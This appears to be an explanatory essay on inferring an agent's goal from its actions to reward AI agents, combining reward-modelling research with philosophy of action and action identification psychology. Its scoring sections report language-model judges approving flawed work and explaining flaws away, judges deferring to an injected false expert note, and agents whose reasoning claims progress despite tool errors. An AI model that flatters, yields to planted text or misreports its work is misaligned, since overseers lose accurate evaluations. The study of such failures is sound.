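# The level of description at which an agent's goal is inferred from its actions

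## One sequence of actions, several true descriptions of its goal

Inferring a goal from actions means working out what an agent was trying to do from what it did. People do this with one another all the time, and computer scientists have long studied it as plan recognition, in which a program receives a series of actions and has to identify the plan or goal that explains them. In every version of the problem, a single action usually has several true descriptions, ranging from the bare movement of a hand or click of a mouse to the action's purposes and effects. A description's distance from the bare movement is its *level of description*. This level matters to people who train AI agents (programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks by clicking, typing, calling other software or moving a robot) because they can use an inferred goal to score the agent's work.

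A household robot lifts a blue mug from a rack, puts it under a coffee machine, presses the button and carries the full mug to the user's desk. Its goal is to grasp the blue mug, but also to make coffee, to bring the user a coffee and to help the user. A recording of the robot's movements would not rule out any of these four descriptions. They can't all be ranked on a single scale, because some differ in purpose, some in level of detail and some in how much of the episode they cover.

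The same ambiguity arises when people use phones and websites. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) had people and models write down what a user had wanted, based only on a recording of the session. They point out that someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that particular restaurant, any restaurant of that cuisine, or just somewhere to eat in the area.

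A few terms need fixing. The *instruction* is the request, in words, that the agent received, say "make me a coffee". The *trajectory* is the record of one attempt at it. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI), writes it as

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T, s_{T+1}),$$

where each $s$ is a screenshot, each $a$ is an action, and the last screenshot comes after the last action. For the robot, $s_1$ would be a camera image of the rack and $a_1$ the reach of the arm towards it. A *judge* is the person or model that decides from the trajectory whether the agent carried out the instruction. An *inferred goal* is the judge's statement, in words, of what the agent was trying to do. A *reward* is a number attached to an attempt. Reinforcement learning changes the agent so that the kinds of attempt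 that earned high numbers become more likely, which means that an agent can also learn from the judge's mistakes.

### Two ways to score an attempt

The usual way to score the robot automatically is *direct judging*, which means giving a model the instruction and the trajectory and asking whether the robot did as it was told. The judge is a function of the instruction and the trajectory that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call such a function a verifier and let it return any real number, optionally with comments. Designs vary in what else the judge sees. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge of a web agent receives the task goal, each action with the page address and the agent's reasoning at that step, a text rendering of the final page, and the first and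 last screenshots.

The alternative is to *infer and compare*:

1. The robot receives "make me a coffee" and acts, which leaves a trajectory.
2. A model reads the trajectory without seeing the instruction and writes down the goal that best explains it, perhaps "make coffee and take it to the desk".
3. A second model, or the same one with a fresh prompt, or a plain formula, compares that sentence with the instruction. The trajectory plays no further part.
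4. The comparison gives a number, and training uses the number as the reward.

The clearest formal statement of this comes from work on written answers, with no agent involved. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, describe a method called FLIP. Write $x$ for the instruction and $y$ for the response. A model sees only the response and produces the instruction $x'$ that would most plausibly have led to it, and the reward is

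$$r = s(x, x'), \qquad x' \sim p(x' \mid y),$$

where $s$ measures how similar two instructions are (they count shared words). Whatever was good or bad about the response has to pass through the one sentence $x'$ to reach the score. Strictly, the reward should average over all the instructions that might lie behind a response, each weighted by its probability. Wang and colleagues replace the average with the single most probable instruction, on the assumption that the probability is sharply peaked there. For the coffee robot that assumption looks shaky.

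### The case for hiding the instruction

The judge is not shown the instruction because a judge who knows it may read it into the actions. Someone who expects to see coffee made in a white mug may overlook that the mug is blue, or notice and decide that blue is close enough.

There is decent evidence that direct judges are biased towards approval. Andrade and colleagues tested models from more than thirteen families on web, desktop and robot tasks and found a strong tendency to approve flawed behaviour, which they call agreement bias. In the worst cases, the judges caught only half of the failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 designs of the scoring prompt, and some judges wrote out reasoning that explained the flaw away. These results are consistent with judges reading the instruction into the actions, but also with models having picked up a general habit of approval in training,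 an explanation that Andrade and colleagues take seriously. In their remedy, the model still sees the instruction, but it first describes what good behaviour would look like, based on the task and the opening screenshot, and only then evaluates the whole trajectory. This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points.

Judges that can gather their own evidence can also be swayed by suggestion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, let judges run code, query databases and inspect files, then added one false sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had reviewed the trajectory and found the requirements unmet (or met, if the judge had been inclined to fail the agent). The sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. With the two Claude models, in 67–75% of these reversals the judge investigated, stated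 the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. However, a hint about the verdict is blunter than an instruction, and on four of the five datasets the false note did more damage when it claimed failure than when it claimed success. The experiment therefore supports the general point that what a judge knows beforehand biases its reading of the evidence, but it does not show that knowing the instruction biases that reading towards approval.

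The head-to-head comparison by Wang and colleagues does not settle this either. On a benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four written responses, thirteen small models averaged 34.5% with FLIP and 17.3% when they rated each response directly (guessing gives 25%). The advantage nearly vanishes with large commercial models. On questions testing whether an answer stays on topic, GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% with direct judging. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to small models being better at generating text than at checking it. If they are right, the results support using infer-and-compare with a small model but provide little evidence about bias.

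Hiding the instruction also means removing it from the agent's written reasoning, as well as from the prompt. Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and that reasoning repeats or paraphrases the user's request. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which infers tasks from trajectories to build training data, discards the reasoning and keeps only the agent's calls to other software and the replies. The paper explains that the agent wrote the reasoning with the original instruction in front of it, and that the reasoning may claim progress where the software returned an error.

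*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) first has a model describe the change between each pair of consecutive screenshots. The model is told that someone is attempting a task, but not which task. A final judge then compares these descriptions with the task goal and a list of required checkpoints. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* gives its judge the goal from the start, but has it answer questions about side effects, looping and efficiency before the question about success, to try to reduce confirmation bias.

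### Published systems that reward an agent this way

For agents that operate software, the nearest published case is Ying, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Iron*, a framework for training agents on desktops, phones and the web. At each step the agent proposes several possible next actions. For each of them the model takes the actions so far, the candidate action and the current screen, and writes down the underlying intent; the instruction is not among the inputs. The model then compares this intent with the instruction and produces two scores, one for agreement and one for disagreement, from which the reward follows:

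$$r = \sigma(z_{\text{align}} - z_{\text{misalign}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the reward is simply the probability the model gives to agreement.

This reward steers a tree search, which tries out branches of possible actions and follows the promising ones. A trajectory whose score passes a threshold becomes a candidate for the training set, so the score mainly selects what the agent later imitates. The training objective also contains a term for the mismatch between intent and instruction, but no reinforcement learning step rewards the agent for its score. Ying and colleagues checked 150 samples at each round of training and found that the accuracy of the match judgements rose from 74.5% to 92.5%. Removing the reward lowered one agent's success rate from 5.95% to 5.35% on a benchmark of desktop tasks and from 21.13% to 19.66% on one of phone tasks,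 which are small effects on a weak agent. The instruction is also not fully hidden from the model, which learns to write intents with the instruction among its inputs in the first stage of training.

The idea is older than language-model agents. In navigation research, where an agent follows directions through a building, *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) trained a critic to score a path by the probability of reconstructing the directions from it, and added that score to the reward in reinforcement learning. The critic produces only a probability, not a written goal. *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation* (2022) uses a "speaker" model to turn the agent's route back into written directions, and the difference from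 the original directions goes to the navigator as feedback. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), a model rewrites an embodied agent's queue of tasks in plain language, and the match with what the user currently wants forms part of the reward. The queue lists what the agent plans to do, so a robot asked for the white mug could plan to fetch it, pick up the blue one, and still have a queue that matches the request.

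For text, FLIP infers an instruction from the response, compares it with the original instruction, and uses the match as the reward in reinforcement learning. After training on 12,000 real user prompts with eight responses each, the model scored on average 2.5 points higher across five benchmarks than before training, and 1.0 point higher than a model trained the same way with a direct judge. No published system appears to do this for an agent that carries out household or office tasks, by inferring the goal from the executed actions alone and rewarding the agent for how well that goal matches the instruction.

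### The white mug

Suppose the instruction is changed to "make coffee in the white mug" and the robot still takes the blue mug. On any ordinary reading, it has failed. A model that sees the trajectory but not the instruction writes "make coffee" as the goal. This matches the instruction, or nearly matches it, because nothing in "make coffee" conflicts with using a white mug. If the model had written "make coffee in the blue mug" instead, the mismatch would be obvious. Both descriptions are true of the same trajectory, but the robot's reward depends on which one the model happens to write.

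The size and even the direction of the difference depend on the comparison rule. If every word is counted, the word overlap measure that Wang and colleagues use would give the "blue mug" sentence 0.83 and "make coffee" only 0.5, so the robot would score higher with the description that exposes the error.

Direct judging has less trouble here because the instruction indicates which details matter. The instruction mentions a colour, so the judge should check the colour; if the user had asked only for coffee, any clean mug would do. *RoboReward* (2026) uses this dependence on the instruction to produce training examples for judges of robot videos. It keeps a video fixed and has a model write new commands, stricter than the original or different from it, that the video does not fully satisfy, so the correct score falls. Hiding the instruction to prevent bias therefore also removes the judge's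 guide to which details matter.

The model that infers the goal must then choose a level of description by itself. Wang and colleagues report no case in their data of two distinct instructions leading to the same response. That is plausible for long written answers, which contain a good deal of detail about the question, but a few minutes of coffee-making contain much less. "Make coffee", "make coffee in the blue mug" and "bring the user a coffee" may be about equally good guesses. Including every visible detail is also risky. If the user had said only "make me a coffee", the description "make coffee in the blue mug" would add a requirement the user never set, and a strict comparison could mark down a robot that did everything right.

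## Three ways in which one description can be higher than another

One description of an agent's actions can be higher than another because it gives their purpose, leaves out detail, or covers more of the episode. "Bring the user a coffee" is higher than "grasp the blue mug" because the robot grasps the mug in order to bring the coffee. "Make coffee" is higher than "make coffee in the blue mug" because it leaves out a detail, and higher than "put the mug under the machine" partly because it covers more of the episode. These three orderings have different implications for what the agent was aiming at.

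### The means-end order

Description A is higher than description B in the *means-end order* if the agent does A by doing B. A visitor sees whether someone is home by pushing a doorbell, and pushes the doorbell by moving a finger, so "see whether someone is home" is the highest of these descriptions and "move a finger" is the lowest. Similarly, the robot starts the coffee machine by pressing a button, and presses the button by extending its arm.

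The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out this "by" relation in 1970, in a book on the theory of human action. Löbner (2018), in *Cascades*, a study of what verbs of action mean, quotes his definition. Applied to the doorbell, its core is that there must be some background conditions C for which the following hold:

1. The push together with C guarantees that the visitor finds out whether someone is home, and neither guarantees it alone.
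2. Without the push, the visitor would not have found out.
3. Without C, the visitor would have pushed the bell and still not found out.

Here C includes a working bell and residents who answer it. For the robot at the coffee machine, it includes power, water and beans.

C often consists of causal facts, as when someone turns on a light by flipping a switch. It can also include a rule, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window, or a software agent buys something by clicking a button marked "Place order". Sometimes a plain fact about the situation is enough. In one of Goldman's examples, someone breaks a promise by coming home after midnight. Similarly, a robot disobeys the user by taking the blue mug after the user asked for the white one. The relevant fact here is the user's instruction, so a model that has to infer the goal without seeing that instruction cannot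 arrive at the description "disobeying the user".

The order of descriptions branches like a tree, so there may be no answer to which of two descriptions on different branches is higher. Goldman describes a man who declines a nomination for vice-president by shaking his head. By declining, he both disappoints his followers and breaks a long-standing tradition, but he doesn't do either of these by doing the other.

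Philosophers including Castañeda and Bennett later found pairs of acts that meet Goldman's definition but that he plainly did not mean to include. Goldman had already said that the notion should not be judged by any one analysis of it, since anyone who has seen a few examples can recognise new ones. That seems a fair defence here, because the ordinary word "by" is a good enough test.

The definition needs one change, though, because Goldman excludes pairs in which one act is a temporal part of the other. Grasping the mug is part of making coffee, so strictly speaking the robot makes coffee only by grasping the mug, placing it under the machine and pressing the button, taken together. Goal inference needs a looser usage that counts each step of a plan as a means to the plan's end. "Make coffee" is then higher than "grasp the blue mug" because the robot grasps the mug in order to make coffee.

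Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a chain contains one act or several. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who works a pump by moving his arm, which replenishes a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She held that he performs one action with a series of descriptions, each giving an intention with which he does what the previous one describes. Donald Davidson agreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out his example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar, all in one action. An older version of the entry states the general principle that if a person does F by doing G, her act of doing F is her act of doing G. Goldman counted several acts because they differ in what they cause. Flipping the switch causes the light to come on, but turning on the light does not cause the switch to flip.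 Löbner suggests that both sides can be right, since there is one doing in the world and many ways to categorise it. Whichever view is right, a judge has to choose among the descriptions.

The direction in which the judge moves through the descriptions matters more. Anscombe finds their order by repeatedly asking "why?", which leads from the arm to the pump to the poisoning. Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on her book, that this reverses the agent's own reasoning, which runs from end to means. The robot works down from a request for coffee to a grasp, so the judge, who starts with the grasp, has to work back up.

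### The generality order

"Make coffee in the blue mug" requires more than "make coffee", but the "by" relation does not hold between them. Defining this difference in requirements exactly takes the relation of *satisfaction*, which Berkovitch and colleagues introduced to grade inferred goals.

They begin with what it is for a trajectory to *fulfil* a task description. If the task is a transaction, such as buying a ticket, the trajectory has to complete what the description requires. If the task is to find something out, the trajectory has to turn up the information, and it does no harm if the page shows other information alongside. Task A then *satisfies* task B in a given environment if every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A would also fulfil B. With $F_E(A)$ for the set of reasonable trajectories in environment $E$ that fulfil A, this becomes

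$$A \text{ satisfies } B \iff F_E(A) \subseteq F_E(B).$$

Description B is higher than description A in the *generality order* if anything that satisfies A also satisfies B, but not the reverse. For example, "purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh" is higher than "purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh", because anyone who buys the earliest ticket has bought a ticket, but someone who buys a ticket may have bought a later one.

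Davidson noticed the same pattern in the logic of ordinary action sentences. If Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight, it follows that he buttered the toast in the bathroom, and from that it follows that he buttered the toast. Davidson explained these inferences by reading the sentence as a claim that an event with certain properties took place:

$$\exists x\,(\text{Buttering}(x) \wedge \text{Agent}(x, \text{Donald}) \wedge \text{Object}(x, \text{toast}) \wedge \text{Location}(x, \text{bathroom}) \wedge \text{Time}(x, \text{midnight})).$$

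Removing the time or the place leaves a weaker claim that is still true. Removing "in the blue mug" likewise moves the robot's description up the generality order.

Satisfaction is broader than this, however, because it can depend on facts about the environment. Berkovitch and colleagues give the example of "find a large dining table" and "find a dining table for 10–12 people", which satisfy each other on a website that classes tables of that size as large. Similarly, if the blue mug is the only one in the kitchen, "make coffee" and "make coffee in the blue mug" satisfy each other, and the difference in generality disappears. A judge who has seen the robot's movements, but not whether there were other mugs, may therefore be unable to tell whether the two descriptions differ in generality.

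The definition also leaves readers to judge what counts as "reasonable", though their judgements may not differ much. When three of the authors independently judged satisfaction on samples from two datasets, their average agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for websites and 0.86 for Android phones. People who had not helped write the definition might agree less.

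The generality order is distinct from the means-end order, though Goldman, with some hesitation, included generality in the latter. He counted saying "hello" loudly as an act that saying "hello" generates when one adds a fact about its manner. This puts the more detailed description on top, whereas the generality order puts it at the bottom. Löbner treats adding detail as a separate relation, for a good reason. Whether flipping the switch turns on the light depends on the wiring, but whoever says "hello" loudly has said "hello", whatever the circumstances. *Actions and Events* (1975) also separates adding detail from causing. It treats an act and the further act it causally generates as two, but reddening and reddening slowly as one event. Anscombe makes a similar point, reported in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, about a man sawing a plank. He may not know that the plank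 is oak, or that it belongs to Smith, but sawing an oak plank is not something he does in addition to sawing the plank.

### Extent

The *extent* of a description is the stretch of the trajectory it covers. If the robot grasps the blue mug in steps 1 to 3 and the coffee is ready at step 9, "grasp the blue mug" covers the first three steps and "make coffee" covers all nine. One description is higher in extent than another if it covers everything the other covers and more.

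It isn't always clear where a stretch begins. Someone who makes an omelet may plan it, check the ingredients, buy milk, melt the butter and break the eggs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the breaks between intending, preparing and making are largely arbitrary from the point of view of the activity itself, while others think they matter. A recording has a definite first step, but it may still be unclear whether the robot begins to make coffee when it reaches for the rack or when it presses the button. The stretch may also contain steps that serve some other purpose, just as someone who is writing a letter this afternoon may at this moment be cooking a snack.

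Extent raises a further problem when an attempt ends early. If a robot making coffee loses power at step 7, "make coffee" is still the right description of what it was trying to do, although its trajectory does not fulfil that goal. Berkovitch and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every recording fulfils the user's intent, which lets them reject any inferred goal that the recording does not fulfil. The assumption suits recordings of people who completed their tasks, but not those of an agent in training, which often fails.

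### How the orders come apart

The table compares pairs of descriptions of the coffee errand. The kitchen in these examples has several mugs, and a robot wipes the counter while the machine runs.

| Pair of descriptions | Means-end order | Generality order | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grasp the blue mug" / "make coffee" | "make coffee" is higher | neither satisfies the other | "make coffee" covers more |
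| "make coffee in the blue mug" / "make coffee" | not ordered | "make coffee" is higher | the same |
| "carry the blue mug to the desk" / "deliver the coffee" | "deliver the coffee" is higher | neither satisfies the other | the same |
| "wipe the counter" / "make coffee" | not ordered | neither satisfies the other | "make coffee" covers more |
| "grasp a mug" / "make coffee" | "make coffee" is higher | "grasp a mug" is higher | "make coffee" covers more |

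"Make coffee" is a higher end than "grasp the blue mug", but doing one doesn't guarantee doing the other, because the robot could grasp the blue mug and put it in the dishwasher, or make coffee in a different mug. "Make coffee in the blue mug" and "make coffee" differ only in generality. Delivering the coffee differs from carrying the mug only in purpose, since the mug could be empty and the user could be in the garden.

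"Make coffee" is higher than "grasp a mug" in order of purpose, but it can be lower in order of generality. If every reasonable way to make coffee in this kitchen involves grasping a mug, then any actions that satisfy "make coffee" also satisfy "grasp a mug", so "grasp a mug" is the more general description. Duration and generality can also conflict. "Make coffee and take it to the desk" covers more of the trajectory than "make coffee" does, but it is less general because it adds a requirement. A request for "the high-level goal" is therefore ambiguous. A model could respond by naming a purpose, leaving out details or summarising a longer stretch, and the results would not be interchangeable.

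### Goals that can coexist and goals that compete

A robot can have the goals of pressing the button, making coffee and bringing the user a coffee at once, because it pursues each for the sake of the next. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, uses the example of a lecturer who types to prepare a handout, and prepares the handout to be ready for a seminar. On his reading of Anscombe, we can say that the lecturer has a single intention or several, one for each description. Two judges who write "make coffee" and "bring the user a coffee" can therefore both be right about the robot, because they name different parts of one plan.

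"Make coffee" and "make coffee in the blue mug" are related differently. Both are true of what the robot did, but they can't both be exact accounts of its aim, because they differ on what would have counted as success. If the robot was aiming only at coffee, a white mug would have served equally well, and the robot would have taken another mug if it had found the blue one dirty. If it was aiming at coffee in the blue mug, it would have washed the blue one. A robot that wants coffee in the blue mug also wants coffee, but "make coffee" is then an incomplete statement of its aim.

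A judge who is unsure how far up a means-end chain to go can list several links without contradiction. But a judge who is unsure whether the goal was "make coffee" or "make coffee in the blue mug" still needs evidence about whether the colour mattered, even after listing both.

Even when an inferred goal includes the colour, it can differ from the instruction for more than one reason. Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. As Thompson explains, if a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective changes his list. The user's instruction is like the shopper's list, and the judge who infers a goal starts in the detective's position. If the user asked for a white mug and the judge infers that the goal was a blue one, the robot may have taken the wrong mug or the judge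 may have misread the colour, and comparing the instruction with the inferred goal does not show which. Even an accurate record of what the robot took is not yet a statement of its aim, because a robot with a faulty camera could have picked up the blue mug while aiming for the white one.

### A side effect that the agent foresaw

In a variation on the pump example, the man knows that the water will poison the household, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He still poisons them by pumping, so the "by" relation puts "poison the inhabitants" above "pump water" whether or not he has any interest in their deaths. Similarly, if the coffee machine wakes a sleeping baby, the robot wakes the baby by pressing the button, even if its only goal is to make coffee. So although every description in a means-end chain can be a goal, the "by" relation alone doesn't show that a description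 is one.

Some effects of an action are easy to exclude from the agent's goals because he doesn't know about them. Davidson's householder doesn't know about the burglar, so he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally. In one of Speaks's examples, a man who is typing doesn't know that he is about to make his computer crash. The pumping man does know about the poisoning, so something other than ignorance has to exclude it from his goals.

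Anscombe's test is that an agent does P in order that Q only if it would treat "but if you do P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If we tell the robot that pressing the button will produce no coffee, it no longer has a reason to press it. If we tell it instead that the baby will sleep through the noise, it will still press the button. Its goal was therefore to make coffee, not to wake the baby.

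The same test works for details. If the robot would still have taken the mug after learning that it was not blue, the colour was not part of its goal, just as waking the baby was not. Incidental details and foreseen side effects pose the same problem for a judge, because both appear in the trajectory and the judge has to decide whether the agent cared about them.

A judge with only a recording cannot tell the robot something and watch what it does next. The recording may still contain some evidence of the robot's aim, for example if the robot presses the button again when no coffee comes but not when the baby stays asleep. Often there will be no such evidence. The agent's own account may not settle the matter either. In discussing the pumping man, Anscombe asks whether people can determine what their intentions are just by what they say they are.

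Correctly leaving a side effect out of the inferred goal can also mislead someone who compares the goal with the instruction. Suppose the user asked the robot to make coffee without waking the baby, and the robot woke the baby. The judge accurately writes "make coffee" as the goal, but that description omits the robot's failure to follow the whole instruction.

### A goal that almost any trajectory fits

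The robot helps the user by making coffee, so "help the user" is above "make coffee" in the means-end order. "Help the user" is usually higher in the generality order too, because nearly every reasonable way of making coffee for someone who asked for it also helps that person. "Help" sets a criterion, that the user should be better off, but doesn't specify a method.

The description can still be true, and a reasonable guess at the agent's purpose. It may well pass Anscombe's test, because a robot that aims to help would stop on learning that the user cannot drink coffee. Anscombe also thought that the question "what for?" ends once the agent has said what makes the thing desirable, and "to help the user" is plausibly such an answer.

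The drawback of the description "help the user" is that it excludes very little. Suppose a household robot's log contains 1,000 errands, of which 950 helped the user and 40 produced coffee, 10 of them in the blue mug. Knowing only that an errand helped the user rules out 5% of the log, while knowing that it produced coffee rules out 96%. A robot that used the blue mug when the user had asked for the white one may still have helped a little, and "help the user" would then be as true of its attempt as of a flawless one. Almost any instruction would normally fit "help the user" too, so there would be at least a partial match, in the terms of Berkovitch and colleagues, nearly every time.

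The description's generality causes the problem, and its height in the means-end order is harmless. "Get the user ready for her nine o'clock call" names a purpose well above "make coffee", but it is still specific, since most errands in the log would not fulfil it and neither would a coffee delivered at noon. A judge can even keep "help the user" without losing anything if the sentence also states the means. "Help the user by making her a coffee in the blue mug" names the higher purpose and still lets the judge see that the robot used the wrong mug.

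## Which level people choose: action identification theory

People who are asked what they are doing usually give one answer without hesitation, although several others would be just as true. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed *action identification theory*, which explains how people arrive at that answer, in a 1985 book and a 1987 article. The theory deals with people who describe their own actions, so it applies only indirectly to judges, who describe someone else's. It is still useful here because Vallacher and Wegner ran experiments in which a small change of circumstances moved people from one level of description to another.

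### The description a person steers by

Vallacher and Wegner call a description of an action an *identity* of it. They rank identities by the "by" relation, so their levels are those of the means-end order. *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) gives the example of someone who prepares for guests by cleaning the house, and cleans the house by washing the floors. All the identities of one action make up its *identity structure*, which runs from the details of movement up to the most distant consequences. The structure branches because the same action can be described in terms of different goals. Someone who opens a door may be going to work, checking for squeaks or letting in fresh air.

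At any moment one identity is *prepotent*, which means that the person has it in mind and steers by it. A person who is eating might think of this as chewing, as overcoming boredom or as gaining weight, and could agree that all three are true, but only one of them guides the eating. Three principles describe how an identity becomes prepotent and how it loses that place:

1. People keep an action going by reference to its prepotent identity.
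2. When a higher and a lower identity are both available, the higher one tends to become prepotent.
3. When people cannot keep the action going under the prepotent identity, a lower one tends to become prepotent.

If only the second principle applied, everyone would adopt the highest-level description available, and a gambler would think of "winning a million dollars" and never of "throwing dice". Under the third principle, people move to a lower level when they can't carry out the action at the higher one. An inexperienced cook who sets out to "cook a meal", for example, has to think about boiling water, or even about finding the kettle. Once the water is boiling, the cook tends to return to a higher-level description. Over time, people settle at the highest level at which they can still carry out the action.

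The prepotent identity is an appealing thing for a judge to infer, because it is a fact about the actor that the judge can get right or wrong. But it can change during an action. A person making coffee who finds the machine's lid jammed will think about the lid for a while. It can also differ between people who make the same movement. Two people may press the same button in the same way, one thinking about the button and the other about her nine o'clock call.

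A high-level identity need not be a goal, because Vallacher and Wegner count an action's effects, as well as the reasons for it, among its higher identities. In the studies by Wegner and colleagues, the high-level identities of drinking coffee include "getting nervous", and those of going to college include "spending money" and "missing more exciting things", which are all side effects, like waking the baby.

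### Difficulty, familiarity and setting

If the third principle is right, making an easy action awkward should lower the level at which people describe it. Wegner and colleagues tested this by inviting 32 students to drink coffee, some from normal cups and some from a cup fixed on top of a tin can full of rocks. Together, the cup and can stood about 20 cm high and weighed half a kilogram. Each student then rated how well 30 descriptions of drinking coffee fitted, on a scale from 1 to 7.

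The researchers calculated how each student's ratings were split between lower and higher descriptions. Seven descriptions of movements, such as "swallowing" and "putting a cup to my mouth", received 43% of the ratings with the normal cup and 55% with the heavy one. The share of "promoting my caffeine habit" and a similar description fell from 12% to 8%. The heavy cup clearly shifted the balance, but the students leaned slightly towards the movements even with the normal cup, since a student who rated all 18 descriptions in the analysis equally would have given the seven movements 39%. The result is therefore better evidence for the third principle than for the second.

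In another of the group's experiments, people ate Cheetos either by hand or with chopsticks, and the chopstick users leaned more towards descriptions of the movements. Difficulty can also arise at more than one level of the same task. In *What am I doing?* (Potts and Carlson, 2022), participants memorised a sequence of letters and reported it by moving a cursor to targets that contained the letters. Small targets made aiming harder, and sequences that kept changing made remembering harder. Both kinds of difficulty affected how participants identified the action, though Potts and Carlson also note some differences from earlier results.

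Familiarity has the opposite effect to difficulty. People who have practised an action rarely need to think about its details, while beginners usually think about little else. A regular user of the coffee machine can start it while thinking about the call, but a guest has to think about where the water goes.

The setting affects which of the many higher identities comes to mind. Wegner and colleagues imagine someone who leaves for work and finds the front door stuck. For a moment the person thinks only about opening the door. Then air rushes in, and the person starts to think of the action as "letting in fresh air" and opens a window as well. A judge would have trouble assigning one goal to the whole episode, since the action's identity changed for the person partway through.

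Success, failure and the audience also affect the level people choose. In *The Presentation of Self Through Action Identification*, Vallacher, Wegner and Frederick (1987) gave 51 students 15 minutes to turn a numeral into an imaginative drawing. They then told each student that an art expert had placed the drawing in the top or bottom quarter of all those seen so far, though the expert was invented and the ranking was random. The students also expected to meet a stranger who would first read their account of what they had been doing. Some were told that the stranger liked boastful people, some that the stranger liked modest people, and the rest were told neither. The account consisted of their ratings of 44 descriptions, which ranged from "I moved my hands" to "I created a work of art".

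Students who believed they had failed described the work at a lower level than those who believed they had succeeded. The level rose when students expected to meet a stranger who liked boasting and fell when they expected one who liked modesty. Vallacher and colleagues explain that a low-level description reveals little about the person who acted. "I operated a screwdriver" gives a listener little reason to think the speaker incompetent, even if the wiring went wrong. Asking people what they were doing is therefore an imperfect way to check an inferred goal, because the level of the answer depends partly on how things went and on who is asking.

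Some people also favour one level across many kinds of action. Vallacher and Wegner (1989), in *Levels of Personal Agency*, measured this with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists everyday actions with a higher and a lower description of each. For ringing a doorbell, people choose between seeing if anyone is home and moving a finger. Those who mostly choose the higher descriptions think of their acts in terms of motives and larger meanings, while those who mostly choose the lower ones think of details and means. Vallacher and Wegner treat this difference as a dimension of personality and relate it to competence, to whether people plan or act on impulse, and to how far their self-concept organises what they do.

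If judges differ in the same way, two of them could lean towards different goals before either has seen the recording. However, the form cannot show which level a person prefers, because it offers only two. Someone who thinks of ringing the bell as calling on a neighbour has to choose between an answer that is too low-level and one that is perhaps not quite right.

### Taking up a meaning that someone else suggests

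A person who has dropped to a low level tends to move up again, but not necessarily to the identity they started with. Wegner and colleagues call this *action emergence*, and they first saw signs of it in a telephone survey about getting married. A month before the wedding, people endorsed descriptions such as "expressing my love". The day before, they endorsed details such as "hiring a photographer" and "saying vows". A month after the wedding, they endorsed these details less and a new high-level description, "getting problems", more.

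The survey showed the order of events but not what caused what, so Wegner and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 61 students wrote lists about going to college. Half listed what they did *as part of* going to college, which produced details such as studying, and half listed what they did *as a result of* it, which produced consequences. Everyone then read a short article, falsely attributed to *The New York Times*, about research by a fictitious Dr Wolfram. In one version he had found that college improves people's sex lives, and in the other that it impairs them. The students rated their agreement with three statements about the findings, giving each student a total score between 3 and 21.

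Students who had listed details believed the article more than those who had listed consequences, whichever version they read. The averages were 11.9 and 10.9 for the optimistic version, and 11.4 and 8.3 for the pessimistic one. The overall difference was statistically significant, though not by much (p < .05). Both averages for the students who listed details were below 12, the midpoint of the scale, so these students were less sceptical of the article's odd claim but still did not accept it on average. Wegner and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that these students came to agree with the article.

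Wegner and colleagues raise another difficulty themselves. Writing down the consequences of college may have committed students to those consequences and made them resist a new one. The students who listed details would then have had no listed consequences to defend. A third group that wrote no list could have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

The second experiment avoided this problem by using the heavy cup, since drinking from an awkward cup doesn't commit anyone to a description. Forty students who drank coffee daily took part, supposedly in a study of coffee's physical effects. About half received the heavy cup, with the explanation that it was safe near electrical equipment. All the coffee was decaffeinated. Each student then filled in one of two loaded questionnaires. In one, they rated how certain they were of 17 statements like "Coffee makes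 me want to go out and do things". The other had parallel statements in which coffee made them want to avoid stimulation. Both questionnaires gave students little chance to deny these effects.

The students then put on headphones and set the music to a comfortable volume, while the experimenter secretly recorded their settings at five points over eight minutes. These are the average settings, on a scale from 1 (very soft) to 7 (very loud):

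| Suggested meaning of drinking coffee | Normal cup | Heavy cup |
|---|---|---|
| It makes me seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| It makes me avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

Among students with the heavy cup, those who had read that coffee makes people seek stimulation set the music 1.44 points louder than those who had read the opposite (p < .05). Among students with a normal cup, what they had read had no significant effect.

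The result is striking because the students changed what they did as well as what they said, but it rests on groups of 8 to 13 people. With the normal cup, the averages differ by almost a full point in the wrong direction. The theory does not predict this difference, which may be chance, yet it accounts for about two fifths of the interaction that Wegner and colleagues report (p < .01). The heavy cup did not significantly raise agreement with the questionnaire as a whole. On the one item about music, average certainty was 2.43 with the heavy cup and 1.74 with the normal one, which is also not a significant difference (p < .09).

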